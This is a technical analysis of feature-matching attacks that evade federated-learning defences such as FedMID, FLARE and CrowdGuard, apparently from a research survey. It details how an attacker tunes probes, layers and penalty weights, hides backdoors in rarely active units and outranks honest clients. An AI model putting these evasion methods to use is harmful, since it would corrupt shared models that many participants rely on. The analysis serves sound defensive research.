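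Suppose that the attack works best at $a = 3$ and that $L_{\text{adv}} = (a-3)^2$. If the attacker multiplies the penalty by a weight $\lambda$, the total loss is

$$L(a) = (a-3)^2 + 0.80\,\lambda a .$$

Setting the derivative $2(a-3) + 0.80\lambda$ to zero gives $a = 3 - 0.4\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker chooses $a = 2.6$ and keeps most of the attack. With $\lambda = 5$, it chooses $a = 1.0$. Once $\lambda$ reaches about 7.5, the best $a$ is zero, so the attacker sends back the global layer unchanged, and the update is perfectly disguised but harmless.

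### The reference model and the probes

Han and colleagues made five choices in their version that another attacker could make differently: the reference model, the probe inputs, the layers, the distance measure and the weight $\lambda$.

The current global model is the easiest reference to obtain because the server sends it to every client. But honest clients' features change a little during local training, so a perfect match would be slightly unusual.

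The difference between the previous and current global models shows how far, and in what direction, the last round of training moved the model. An attacker could add that difference to the current global model to guess where honest clients are heading. The previous model itself is out of date as a target, since matching it would undo the last round's progress.

The attacker can also train a model honestly on its own clean data and use that as the reference. This requires a second training run, but the reference then changes as an honest client's model would. With non-IID data, it resembles the model of an honest client holding the attacker's data, and that client may itself look unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest a related method for detectors that reject updates above a secret size limit. The attacker trains several models, measures the size of their updates, and assumes that the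 limit is near the top of that range, because a server has to accept most honest clients.

In the linear example, suppose that honest training would set the new weight to 0.5. If the attacker uses an honestly trained reference, the penalty becomes $0.80\lambda|a - 0.5|$. The best $a$ is still $3 - 0.4\lambda$ until it reaches 0.5 at $\lambda = 6.25$, and it stays at 0.5 for larger $\lambda$. So the reference determines the attacker's final model here only when the penalty is strong.

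The probe inputs should resemble the defender's. Against FedMID, the attacker can use noise, because it knows the distribution, though not the server's particular draws. Against FLARE, it needs clean images like the few that the server holds. Against CrowdGuard, the attacker's own training images are the nearest substitute for the validating clients' data. An attacker with the wrong probes is like one who tests only $(1,0)$, whose penalty is zero even though the defence measures the whole change.

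Too few probes cause the same problem. A unit in the first layer of the MNIST network has 784 incoming weights. If the attacker reuses the same 100 noise images, those weights can change in at least 684 independent directions without affecting the unit on any of the images. The server's noise would expose such a change. The attacker can avoid this by drawing new noise at every step. The problem is smaller in the early layers of convolutional networks, because a filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image has only 27 weights, and one 32 × 32 noise image contains about a thousand patches.

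A backdoor attacker also has to keep triggered images out of the probes, because matching the global model's features on those images would work directly against the backdoor.

### Layers, distance and weight

The FedMID paper writes the penalty for one layer $l$, although the defence scores every layer and the logits. An attacker who matches only that layer can still change the layers after it. For example, the attacker could match the penultimate layer and alter only the final one, giving each class the weights that belonged to the next class. The penalty would be zero, but the model would misclassify every image it used to classify correctly.

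An attacker facing a defence that inspects many layers would naturally add up a penalty for each. A plain sum would give more weight to the early layers, because they have more activations and Euclidean distance grows with the number of activations. In a common version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, an early block outputs 65,536 activations per image and the penultimate layer outputs 512. If every activation shifts by 0.01, the distance is 2.56 in the early block and 0.23 in the penultimate layer. FedMID rescales its scores layer by layer, so an attacker imitating it would rescale the penalties too.

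The distance measure also affects how the penalty behaves near zero. With plain Euclidean distance, the penalty in the linear example has the same slope, $0.80\lambda$, however close $a$ is to zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ eliminates the attack. If the attacker squares the distance, the average over Gaussian probes is $a^2$, the total loss is $(a-3)^2 + \lambda a^2$, and the best $a$ is $3/(1+\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ grows, this value at first falls faster than it does with plain distance, but it never reaches zero.

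| $\lambda$ | Best $a$, plain distance | Best $a$, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.27 |

Neither version measures what FedMID measures. The penalty compares features coordinate by coordinate, while FedMID compares the distances between probes. The two are related, because if two probes' features move by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the distance between them can change by at most $d_1 + d_2$. Averaging over all pairs gives

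$$\mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(\text{malicious}, \text{global}) \le 2\,L_{\text{reg}} .$$

A small penalty therefore guarantees a small FedMID distance to the global model at that layer. But reordering or rotating a layer's features can make the penalty large without changing FedMID's distances, so the penalty rules out many changes that FedMID can't detect. Reassigning the final layer is one such change. It only reorders the class scores, so the distances between probes stay the same even at the logits, which FedMID also checks, and FedMID would give this model exactly the same score as the unmodified global model.

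The last of the five parts is the weight, $\lambda$. Han and colleagues leave it out for simplicity, which amounts to setting $\lambda = 1$. The effect of that value depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty at that layer ten times as large. In the linear example, this rescaling would turn $\lambda = 1$ into an effective 10 and reduce the attack from 2.6 to zero. An attack that fails at one value of $\lambda$ may therefore have failed only because that value was wrong. An attacker can try several values, or replace $\lambda$ with an explicit limit on the distance.

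### Why non-linear networks leave more room

In the linear layer, the attacker can't achieve both the full attack and a perfect match. The shift in unit 1 is always proportional to $x_2$, so a change large enough to matter on one input shows up on all the others. Non-linear units remove that proportionality.

Suppose the network has an unused hidden unit, and the attacker makes it compute $\max(0, x_2 - 3)$. The attacker then feeds this unit's output into unit 1 with weight $a$, instead of feeding in $x_2$ directly. A standard normal value exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws, so the hidden unit almost always outputs zero on Gaussian probes, and its average output is about 0.00038. The penalty at unit 1 falls from $0.80a$ to $0.00038a$, roughly two thousand times less. With $\lambda = 5$, the best $a$ rises from 1.0 to 2.999. If the attacker's trigger sets $x_2$ to 5, the hidden unit outputs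 2 and unit 1 shifts by about 6. Matching the hidden unit's own layer as well would hardly help the defender, because the unit outputs zero on nearly every probe, as it did before the attacker changed it.

This construction is hand-built, and gradient descent may not find one as neat. But large networks can behave normally on one set of inputs and abnormally on another in many ways. Bagdasaryan and colleagues name spare capacity as one reason backdoors succeed. They note that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned its main task but not what else it has learned.

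A backdoor benefits most from this, since its triggered images can be unlike anything the defender tests. An untargeted attack must do its damage on ordinary images. If the probes are noise, the attacker can still exploit the difference between noise and photographs. If they are real images, as in FLARE and CrowdGuard, the attacker has much less room, because the model must look normal on inputs that closely resemble those it must fail on. The attacker then has to rely on images that the probes don't cover, or on layers that the defence doesn't inspect.

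### Earlier attacks that add a penalty

The idea of adding stealth to the training loss is older than FedMID. In 2018 two groups used it against servers that inspect parameters.

Bhagoji and colleagues considered a server that checks each client's model for accuracy on validation data and for its distance from the other updates. Their attacker minimises

$$b\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{train}} + \rho\,\bigl\lVert \Delta_m^{t} - \bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}^{\,t-1} \bigr\rVert_2 .$$

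Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the image that the attacker wants misclassified, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on correctly labelled data. The attacker boosts the target loss by a factor $b = 10$. The last term measures how far the malicious update $\Delta_m^t$ lies from the other clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker uses the previous round because it can't see the current updates, and it can work out that average by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the training loss alone wouldn't keep the update near the honest ones, since a network can reach a similar loss with many different parameter settings.

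Bhagoji and colleagues set their weight $\rho$ to 0.0001, much smaller than FedMID's implicit 1, though the two weights multiply different quantities. With the stealth terms, the malicious model's validation accuracy was within ten percentage points of the global model's in 10 of 15 rounds; without them, it never was. To do better, they alternated between the two aims instead of minimising a single sum, taking ten steps towards accuracy and closeness for every step towards the misclassification. The malicious model then passed the accuracy check, and its distances from honest updates followed the distances among the honest updates. Alternating also gives the attacker finer control than one fixed weight does.

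Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a more general method, constrain-and-scale. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{model}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ covers both the main task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ can be whatever the server's anomaly detector measures. Dividing by $\alpha$ shows that this is the same as a penalty with weight $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\lambda = 9$. For a detector that checks the cosine similarity between each client's parameters and the global model's, Bagdasaryan and colleagues set $L_{\text{ano}}$ to one minus that similarity. They tested it on a backdoor that made a word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The penalty produced a stronger backdoor, and a model closer to the global one, than their simpler method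 of training freely and then scaling the update up only as far as the detector allows. Against detectors that look only at the size of the weights, the simpler method worked better.

FedMID's third scenario is constrain-and-scale with feature distance as the anomaly term and without the scaling step. In the original method, the attacker finishes by multiplying its update, by 100 in the main experiments, so that it survives averaging. Scaling fits badly with feature matching because the server examines the enlarged model, not the one whose features the attacker matched. In the linear example, multiplying an update of $a = 1$ by 10 raises the average shift on Gaussian probes from 0.8 to 8. In a deep network, the shift isn't proportional to the multiplier. An attacker who wants both scaling and feature matching would have to compute the penalty on the scaled model that it will send.

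Later attacks kept the distance between parameters and varied the rest. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fabricated Flips*, assume an attacker who has no data and cannot see honest updates. It generates synthetic images with the help of the global model, trains on them with a wrong or arbitrary label, and adds

$$L_d = \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2 - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $w$ stands for the malicious parameters. Huang and colleagues intend this to make the malicious step resemble the global model's last step. But the second term doesn't contain $w$, so it has no effect on the gradient, and what remains is an ordinary penalty on distance from the global model. Squaring the whole difference would have done what they describe. The attack is effective all the same. With 20% of clients malicious and the server using MultiKrum, both of its variants cut CIFAR-10 accuracy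 from 50% to about 24%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the squared version of this penalty, with an adjustable weight, in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*. They simulate a mobile network whose base stations jointly train a model that decides when each station should sleep to save energy. The attacker reverses the training objective so that the stations it controls learn to choose the worst action, while the penalty keeps their models' parameters near the global model's.

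A penalty on parameters hides an attack poorly from a defence that compares features, because two parameter changes of the same size can affect the features very differently. A feature penalty allows any parameter change that leaves the probes' features unchanged, so the attacker needs both penalties if the server inspects both parameters and features.

### Feature collision in data poisoning

Attacks on ordinary, centralised training had used feature matching for another purpose. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular target image $t$, without tampering with any labels. The attacker starts from an innocent image $b$ of another class and looks for

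$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $f$ gives the features at the penultimate layer. The result looks like $b$ to a person, who labels it correctly, but its features collide with the target's. When the victim trains on it, the classifier learns to assign features like these to $b$'s class, and the target goes with them.

This formula reverses the roles in FedMID's. Here the attacker changes an image and leaves the network alone, so the feature term causes the harm and the pixel term disguises it. In the federated attack, the feature term is the disguise, because the attacker changes the network and leaves the probes alone. Both attacks rely on non-linearity. Shafahi and colleagues say that an image can be close to $b$ in pixels and close to $t$ in features because $f$ is complex and non-linear.

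The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials on a network that told dogs from fish, when only the final layer was retrained. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. A single poisoned image failed when every layer of a CIFAR-10 network was retrained, because the early layers adjusted until the image's features were back among those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint trace of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

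A federated attacker doesn't have this difficulty when the server inspects its model, because the attacker submits the weights directly and nobody retrains them before the check. But the choice of probes raises a similar problem. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images with similar features in one network may have quite different features in another. Likewise, two networks that agree on one set of probes may disagree on another.

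Later poisoning attacks did not require an exact match. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes the convex polytope attack, in which the target's features only have to be a weighted average of the features of several poisoned images. A similar relaxation would help a federated attacker. Honest clients' features already differ from one another, so a malicious model's features only need to fall within that spread rather than match the global model's exactly. The further they are allowed to be from the global model's features, the more of the attack is preserved.

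### Honest clients may do the same

Keeping features close to the global model's isn't in itself a sign of an attack. Honest clients with non-IID data have a reason to do it too, because a model that trains for long on one client's skewed data drifts away from the global model and learns poorer features. Li, He and Song (2021), in *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, proposed a method called MOON to limit this. For each training image, a client compares three feature vectors: $z$ from the model it is training, $z_{\text{glob}}$ from the global model, and $z_{\text{prev}}$ from its own model of the previous round. It then adds $\mu\,\ell_{\text{con}}$ to its usual loss, with

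$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_{\text{glob}})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_{\text{glob}})/\tau) + \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_{\text{prev}})/\tau)} .$$

Here sim is cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss falls as $z$ gets closer to the global model's features and further from the old local ones. Unlike FedMID's attacker, a MOON client uses its real training images and needs no noise.

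With ten clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, MOON reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for FedAvg. FedProx, an older method that penalises distance between parameters instead, reached 66.9%. Li and colleagues had to tune the weight $\mu$ for each dataset. Of the four values they tried, from 0.1 to 10, the best was 5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on two image datasets with more classes. An attacker will probably need to tune its own weight in a similar way.

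If honest clients use MOON, their features should stay closer to the global model's, which makes the global model a better target for an attacker to imitate. The honest clients' features should also be closer to one another, so a defence could detect smaller deviations. Experiments would be needed to determine which effect matters more.

Both uses of the global model depend on it being uncorrupted. *FedDefender* (2023) tested honest clients that learn from the global model's outputs. Existing methods lost much of their accuracy when attackers had heavily corrupted that model under plain averaging, and did better when MultiKrum had kept it cleaner. A corrupted global model is also a worse stand-in for honest clients, unless those clients are copying it too.

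## When a model that mimics the global model passes as honest

Han and colleagues' attacker imitates the global model, but FedMID compares clients only with one another to score them. The disguise works only if a small penalty keeps the malicious model's anomaly score close to the score the global model would get, and if that score is good.

### From the penalty to the score

The FedMID paper gives no formula connecting the two quantities, but one follows from the triangle inequality. Write $m$ for the malicious model, $g$ for the global model and $j$ for any other client's model. At a given layer, FedMID's distance is the average absolute difference between two tables of numbers, so a detour through $g$ can't be shorter than the direct route from $m$ to $j$:

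$$\mathrm{Dist}(m,j) \le \mathrm{Dist}(m,g) + \mathrm{Dist}(g,j) \le 2L_{\text{reg}} + \mathrm{Dist}(g,j) .$$

The second step uses the earlier inequality $\mathrm{Dist}(m,g) \le 2L_{\text{reg}}$. The anomaly score is the median of a client's distances to the others. If every number in a list rises by at most $2L_{\text{reg}}$, so does the median, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Anom}(m) \le \mathrm{Anom}(g) + 2L_{\text{reg}} ,$$

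where $\mathrm{Anom}(g)$ is the score the attacker would get by sending back the global model unchanged. The same argument in the other direction gives $\mathrm{Anom}(m) \ge \mathrm{Anom}(g) - 2L_{\text{reg}}$. So a close mimic gets roughly the global model's score, good or bad.

If the global model would score 1.0 at some layer and an honest client scores 1.3, the attacker is certain to look more normal than that client there as long as $L_{\text{reg}}$ is below 0.15. In practice, $L_{\text{reg}}$ can probably be well above 0.15, because the bound is loose. If each probe's features shift by a small distance $d$ in a random direction in a 512-unit layer, the distance between two probes typically changes by about $0.05d$, while the bound allows for $2d$.

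The bound covers only the layer that the attacker matched. It also holds only if the attacker runs batch normalisation as the server does, in training mode, where each probe's features depend on the rest of the batch. An attacker who mixes the noise images with training photographs, or who uses the stored statistics, matches features that the server never computes.

Finally, $L_{\text{reg}}$ has to be the penalty on the server's own noise images, which the attacker never sees. An attacker who draws new noise at every training step can expect about the same average penalty on those images as in training, but one who reuses a fixed set can't.

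FedMID's aggregation procedure already draws its own noise each time it runs. This adds almost no overhead and defeats an attacker who has matched only a fixed set of probes, but it does little against one who has matched the whole distribution. In the earlier example, the hidden unit responds only when an input exceeds 3. A set of 100 probes contains such a value 13% of the time, and a set of 1,000 contains one 74% of the time. But FedMID averages over all pairs of probes, so a single deviating probe among 100 changes the distance by at most 2% of the shift in that probe's response. Adding probes makes a deviation more likely but dilutes its effect at the same rate. The server could use the largest difference instead of the average, but any odd response from an honest model would then affect the result, and the server would reject more honest clients.

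The server could also keep the distribution secret, for instance by blurring the noise in an undisclosed way. The attacker's penalty would then no longer guarantee that the malicious model passes as honest. But this defence would fail once someone learned the secret, and by Kerckhoffs' principle a robustness claim shouldn't depend on such secrecy.

### When the global model looks normal

How well the global model scores depends on how honest clients' models move during local training. We can picture each model as a point in Euclidean space, with the global model at the origin. FedMID doesn't use Euclidean distance, so the numbers are only an illustration.

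Suppose each honest client moves one unit from the global model, all in directions at right angles to one another. Any two of them are $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$ apart, but each is only 1 from the global model. A client that returns the global model therefore looks more normal than any client that trained honestly. Now suppose the honest clients also share a movement of 3 units, at right angles to their individual ones, because they are all learning something the global model hasn't yet learned. The distance between two honest clients is still 1.41, since the shared part cancels, but each is now $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.16$ from the global model, so a client that returns it stands out.

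To do damage, an attacker also has to move. If it moves $x$ units in a direction of its own and the shared movement is $S$, its distance from each honest client is $\sqrt{1+S^2+x^2}$, which is no more than 1.41 as long as $S^2 + x^2 \le 1$.

| Shared movement $S$ | Between honest clients | From the global model to an honest client | Cosine similarity of honest updates | Furthest the attacker can move |
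|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 0.90 | No room |

The break-even point is a cosine similarity of 0.5 between honest updates, or an angle of 60 degrees. Measured values fall on both sides of it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared all pairs of honest updates and found that they had almost identical directions under FedAvg with IID data, which would expose a mimic. With non-IID data the directions were less similar. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021), Charles, Garrett and colleagues trained a word predictor on Stack Overflow posts, with one author per client and 50 clients per round. Under FedAvg the clients' updates were almost orthogonal on average, as they were in the paper's other tasks. That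 is close to the top row of the table, where the mimic does best.

The length of the global model's step gives the same information. *FedCos* (2022) notes that the global model moves as far as the individual clients do with IID data, but only $1/\sqrt{N}$ as far when $N$ clients move in orthogonal directions. An attacker can compare the two lengths, because it knows the global model's last step and can train one model honestly to see how far a typical client moves. With ten clients of equal weight, a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a global step 0.74 times as long as a client's update. Below that ratio, mimicking the global model is a good way to avoid detection, but above it the attacker would do better to add the last global step to its reference model.

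These measurements all concern parameters, but FedMID compares tables of distances between features. Clients whose parameters moved in unrelated directions may still have changed their features in a common way, for example by learning to separate the same inputs. The mimic would then stand out even though the clients' updates were orthogonal. Testing this would require comparing the honest clients and the global model using FedMID's own distance.

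Skewed client data should help a mimicking model pass as honest, because the skew adds movement specific to each client. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) bounds how far federated training can diverge from training on the pooled data. One term of the bound is proportional to the difference between a client's class proportions and the overall proportions, and it grows with every local training step. Because the bound is an upper limit, it suggests the direction of the effect but not its size.

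The stage of training probably matters too. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) uses a simplified model in which each client's loss is quadratic and local training moves the client a fraction of the way to its own optimum. The shared part of the clients' movement then points from the global model to the centre of their optima. It shrinks as the global model approaches that centre, but the differences between the clients' optima remain. Suppose the optima lie one unit from their centre in nearly orthogonal directions, the global model starts 3 units away, and clients go halfway to their optima in each round. The shared part is 3 times as long as the individual part in the first round, 1.5 times in the second and 0.75 times in the third. So from the third round on, a model that mimics the global model looks more normal than the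 honest clients' models.

Real networks take longer, but a backdoor attacker loses little by waiting through the early rounds, when mimicry works worst. Rieger and colleagues point out that backdoors are harder to plant before the model reaches a certain accuracy.

The effect of more local epochs is less clear. In the quadratic model, if the bowls are equally steep, longer local training increases the shared and individual movements by the same factor without changing their ratio, although the global model reaches the centre in fewer rounds. In deep networks, clients that train for longer may also drift further apart. Han and colleagues varied data skew and the number of local epochs, but only against attackers who weren't mimicking anything.

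### Where the harm comes from

A client that sends back the global model unchanged is a free-rider, someone who wants the finished model without contributing to it. Fraboni and colleagues proved, for their simplified setting, that training with such clients still converges in expectation to the model the honest clients would have produced. If free-riders hold 20% of the weight, each round moves the global model 80% as far as it otherwise would. Under plain averaging, a perfect mimic therefore only slows training down.

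To do real damage, the malicious model has to behave differently from the global model on inputs unlike the probes, in layers the attacker left unmatched, or in some way that the defence's distance measure ignores, such as a reordering of the class scores. Similarly, *SPA* (2025) observes that attacks which keep strictly to the global model's weights limit their own backdoors. When Rieger and colleagues let attackers adapt to CrowdGuard, those who put too much effort into disguising their models ended up with backdoors so weak that averaging erased them.

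A backdoor should get round this more easily than an untargeted attack. Wang and colleagues' inequality for FLARE gives the minimum change in features needed for each error. Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.9 for the right class and 0.1 for one other. To make the two equal, the probabilities have to move by at least 0.57 in Euclidean distance, so with an unchanged final layer $\Omega$ the penultimate features have to move by at least $0.57/\lVert\Omega\rVert_2$. An untargeted attacker needs such a shift on every ordinary image it wants the model to get wrong, but a backdoor attacker needs it only on images with the trigger, which the server doesn't have. Han and colleagues add that untargeted attacks usually need large changes to the weights.

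Probing with noise gives an untargeted attacker some extra freedom, but only in the deeper layers. Matching the responses to noise nearly determines the filters in the early convolutional layers, so those layers also process photographs normally.

The theoretical limit on detection is worse for backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to build a backdoor from a digital signature scheme so that, without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. A defender's probes would therefore reveal nothing in the outputs. That guarantee assumes the examiner sees only outputs, whereas FedMID and CrowdGuard examine the hidden layers, where the signature check would have to take place.

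A federated backdoor must also survive averaging, which can weaken it by more than the attacker's share of the average suggests. For example, the hidden unit that computes $\max(0, x_2 - 3)$ feeds unit 1 with weight $a$. If the attacker is one of ten equally weighted clients and the other nine leave the unit's weights at zero, averaging divides both the incoming and the outgoing weights by ten, so the effect on unit 1 falls to a hundredth. The attacker can recover by sending the same unit in every round. After ten rounds, the averaged weights reach 65% of their intended values, and the effect reaches 42% of its intended size. By then the global model contains much of the backdoor, so matching it no longer hinders the attack.

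The defender can counter this by probing models with real data, as FLARE does, but Rieger and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that the server has such data. If the probe images all come from one class, as in most of FLARE's experiments, an untargeted attacker could match the features for that class and reduce accuracy on the other nine.

CrowdGuard checks models on the clients' own data. Rieger and colleagues give this as the main reason adaptive attackers failed against it, since an attacker can't tune its model to look honest on images it doesn't have. That advantage should be smaller when data are IID, because the attacker's own images then resemble everyone else's. CrowdGuard also requires a lot of communication and computation. With 20 clients, the server receives 20 models in each round and sends out 400 copies, and running the models takes up two thirds of each client's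 checking time. If some clients lack the hardware for a protected environment, the server can let a subset do the checking, but an honest majority among the checkers is then no longer guaranteed.

Checking more layers closes the gap left by a single-layer check such as FLARE's. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) shows why this matters with an attack that swaps layers between an honest and a malicious model to find the ones that carry the backdoor. Small changes to those layers were enough to compromise the global model.

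Inspecting every layer takes memory, about 94,000 numbers per image in CrowdGuard's small version of ResNet-18. Adding layers can hide an anomaly as well as reveal one, depending on how the server combines their scores. FedMID averages its normalised scores, so a model that is the worst of the round at one layer out of ten and the best at the other nine gets 0.1, close to the best possible score of 0. Using the worst layer's score instead would fix this, but most honest clients look unusual at some layer, so more of them would lose weight in the aggregate.

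### A good rank is enough

In the top row of the table, the mimic is at distance 1 from each honest client, while the honest clients are 1.41 from one another. Any detector designed to measure this difference could immediately identify the mimic, but FedMID doesn't check for it. FedMID gives full weight to the best-scoring half of the clients, so the attacker only needs to rank in that half and can still be distinguishable from an honest client.

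Suppose a round has eight honest clients, with anomaly scores spread evenly from 1.3 to 1.5, and two mimics that both score 1.0. Assume each client's score is the same at every layer. The mimics and the three lowest-scoring honest clients make up the top half and get full weight. FedMID scales scores between the best and the worst, so the mimics' low scores widen the range and leave the honest clients towards its upper end. The other five honest clients then score too poorly to get any weight. The mimics end up with 40% of the total weight, twice their share under plain averaging.

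They could also be much less careful. Both stay in the top half as long as they score better than the fourth-best honest client, whose score is 1.39. The bound guarantees this for any $L_{\text{reg}}$ below 0.19.

FLARE would favour the mimics even more, if its MMD ranks the models as the distances in the picture do. Each honest model's five votes go to the two mimics and three honest models, so each mimic receives nine votes and each honest model four on average. If every honest model gets exactly four, then with FLARE's temperature of 1 the two mimics together take 97% of the weight. Even mimics that return the global model unchanged would then do serious harm, because the global model would almost stop moving. The example is idealised, and FLARE trains the initial model on the server's examples, which is meant to keep honest models close together. But the example shows that rewarding closeness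 to other models can favour the models in the middle.

The defender could drop the guarantee of full weight for the best half. Han and colleagues included it because it makes training more stable in rounds without attackers, so dropping it would risk that stability. Dropping it also wouldn't be enough by itself to stop the mimics in the example, since they have the best scores in the round and would get full weight from the formula anyway.

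### Testing for models that changed too little

A more direct defence is to treat unusual closeness to the global model as suspicious, as CrowdGuard already does to some extent. Fraboni and colleagues note that a simple server-side check catches clients who return the global model unchanged, whereas defences that look for outliers generally miss them. To evade such a check, the free-riders in their paper add random noise to the parameters.

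Work on free-riders has since produced stronger tests. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studies clients who train honestly for two rounds and then submit the global model's previous step, sometimes with noise, as their own work. Each client reports how often each weight in the penultimate layer changed by more than the average during local training. The server works out what the report for a copied step would look like, looks for clients whose reports resemble it, and also compares the clients' reports with one another. With one free-rider among ten clients, the mean F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed free-riders and false alarms, was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings.

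The exception was 0.86, on non-IID income data. In one of the five runs, an honest client's pattern happened to resemble the copied one, and the server flagged that client. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of clients, which Nakamura considers acceptable for a few organisations but possibly impractical for large numbers of devices.

A feature-matching attacker would probably pass this test, because it really does train. Its weights change through ordinary gradient descent, and only its responses to the probes stay the same. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It looks for evidence of genuine training by trying to infer which examples, or what kind of examples, a client trained on, and a malicious client that has trained on its own images would leave such evidence. The method also requires the server to carry out a privacy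 attack on every client, in a system meant to keep their data private.

The server would therefore have to apply the test to features and reject models whose responses to the probes changed too little. Some honest clients would fail this test, because a client whose data the global model already fits well has little to change, and a client using MOON deliberately stays close to the global model. Tests of this general kind can also be slow to detect free-riders. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated free-riders who trained on copies of a very small amount of data, and its method detected them with high accuracy only towards the middle and later phases of training.

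An attacker who knows about the lower limit can aim for a typical distance from the global model instead of the smallest possible one. In the top row of the table, an attacker who moves one unit in its own direction is 1 from the global model and 1.41 from every honest client, the same distances as for an honest client. It can use that whole unit for the attack. The mimics that fail the test are the ones that moved least and so had the least room to do harm. However, by forcing the attacker to move as far as everyone else, the test stops it from automatically outranking the honest clients. Under FedMID, it would have to compete with them for a place in the top half.

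## What published tests of feature matching found

The FedMID, FLARE and CrowdGuard papers each tested their own defence against attackers who knew how it worked, and each concluded that the defence had held. FedMID's test covers the most datasets and uses the simplest form of the feature-matching penalty.

### FedMID on four datasets

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round, so a typical round included two attackers. Even when all four attackers were picked, which happened in about 4% of rounds, the other six clients were honest, so every round had the honest majority that FedMID requires. Each client made one pass through its data per round, and the data were non-IID, with β = 0.5.

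Besides CIFAR-10, the test used CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes). Each cell in the table shows FedMID's result against the ordinary attack, then its result after the attackers added the penalty. All figures are percentages, averaged over the end of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, untargeted attack | ASR, backdoor attack | Accuracy, backdoor attack |
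|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.8 → 70.5 | 11.8 → 13.6 | 74.3 → 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 48.2 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 48.2 → 49.2 |
| SVHN | 93.0 → 93.3 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 93.1 → 93.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 36.7 → 34.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 36.1 → 33.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the loss of performance "remains minimal" even when attackers know the defence and try to evade it. There is a good case for this, since eight of the twelve figures changed by one point or less and the backdoor didn't take hold on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 13.6%, which is lower than any of the paper's ten rival defences achieved against the ordinary attack, which wasn't designed to beat them.

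The rival singled out for comparison is RFA in the paper's text but FedCPA in its table. RFA takes a geometric median of the clients' models, while FedCPA compares the parameters that matter most in each client's model. "RFA" is probably a mistake, because the figures in the table match FedCPA's results elsewhere in the paper, and FedCPA ranked best among the rivals against the ordinary attacks. The choice of rival affects one claim, that FedMID under adaptive attack still has a lower ASR than this rival. RFA's ASR was 44.8% on CIFAR-10 and 11.4% on TinyImageNet, so FedMID would beat it easily on both. Against FedCPA, FedMID is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-10, where its ASR is 13.6% and FedCPA's is 18.5%. On the other three datasets, the two are within about 0.1 points.

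### How much of the benefit survived the untargeted attack

The penalty lowered FedMID's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.3 points, from 74.8%. Plain averaging reached 67.8% under the ordinary attack, so FedMID had raised accuracy by only 7.0 points. The penalty removed about three-fifths of that gain, and the same calculation gives a similar share for TinyImageNet.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, ordinary attack | FedMID, ordinary attack | FedMID, adaptive attack | Share of the gain lost |
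|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.2 | None |
| SVHN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.3 | None |
| TinyImageNet | 33.0 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 62% |

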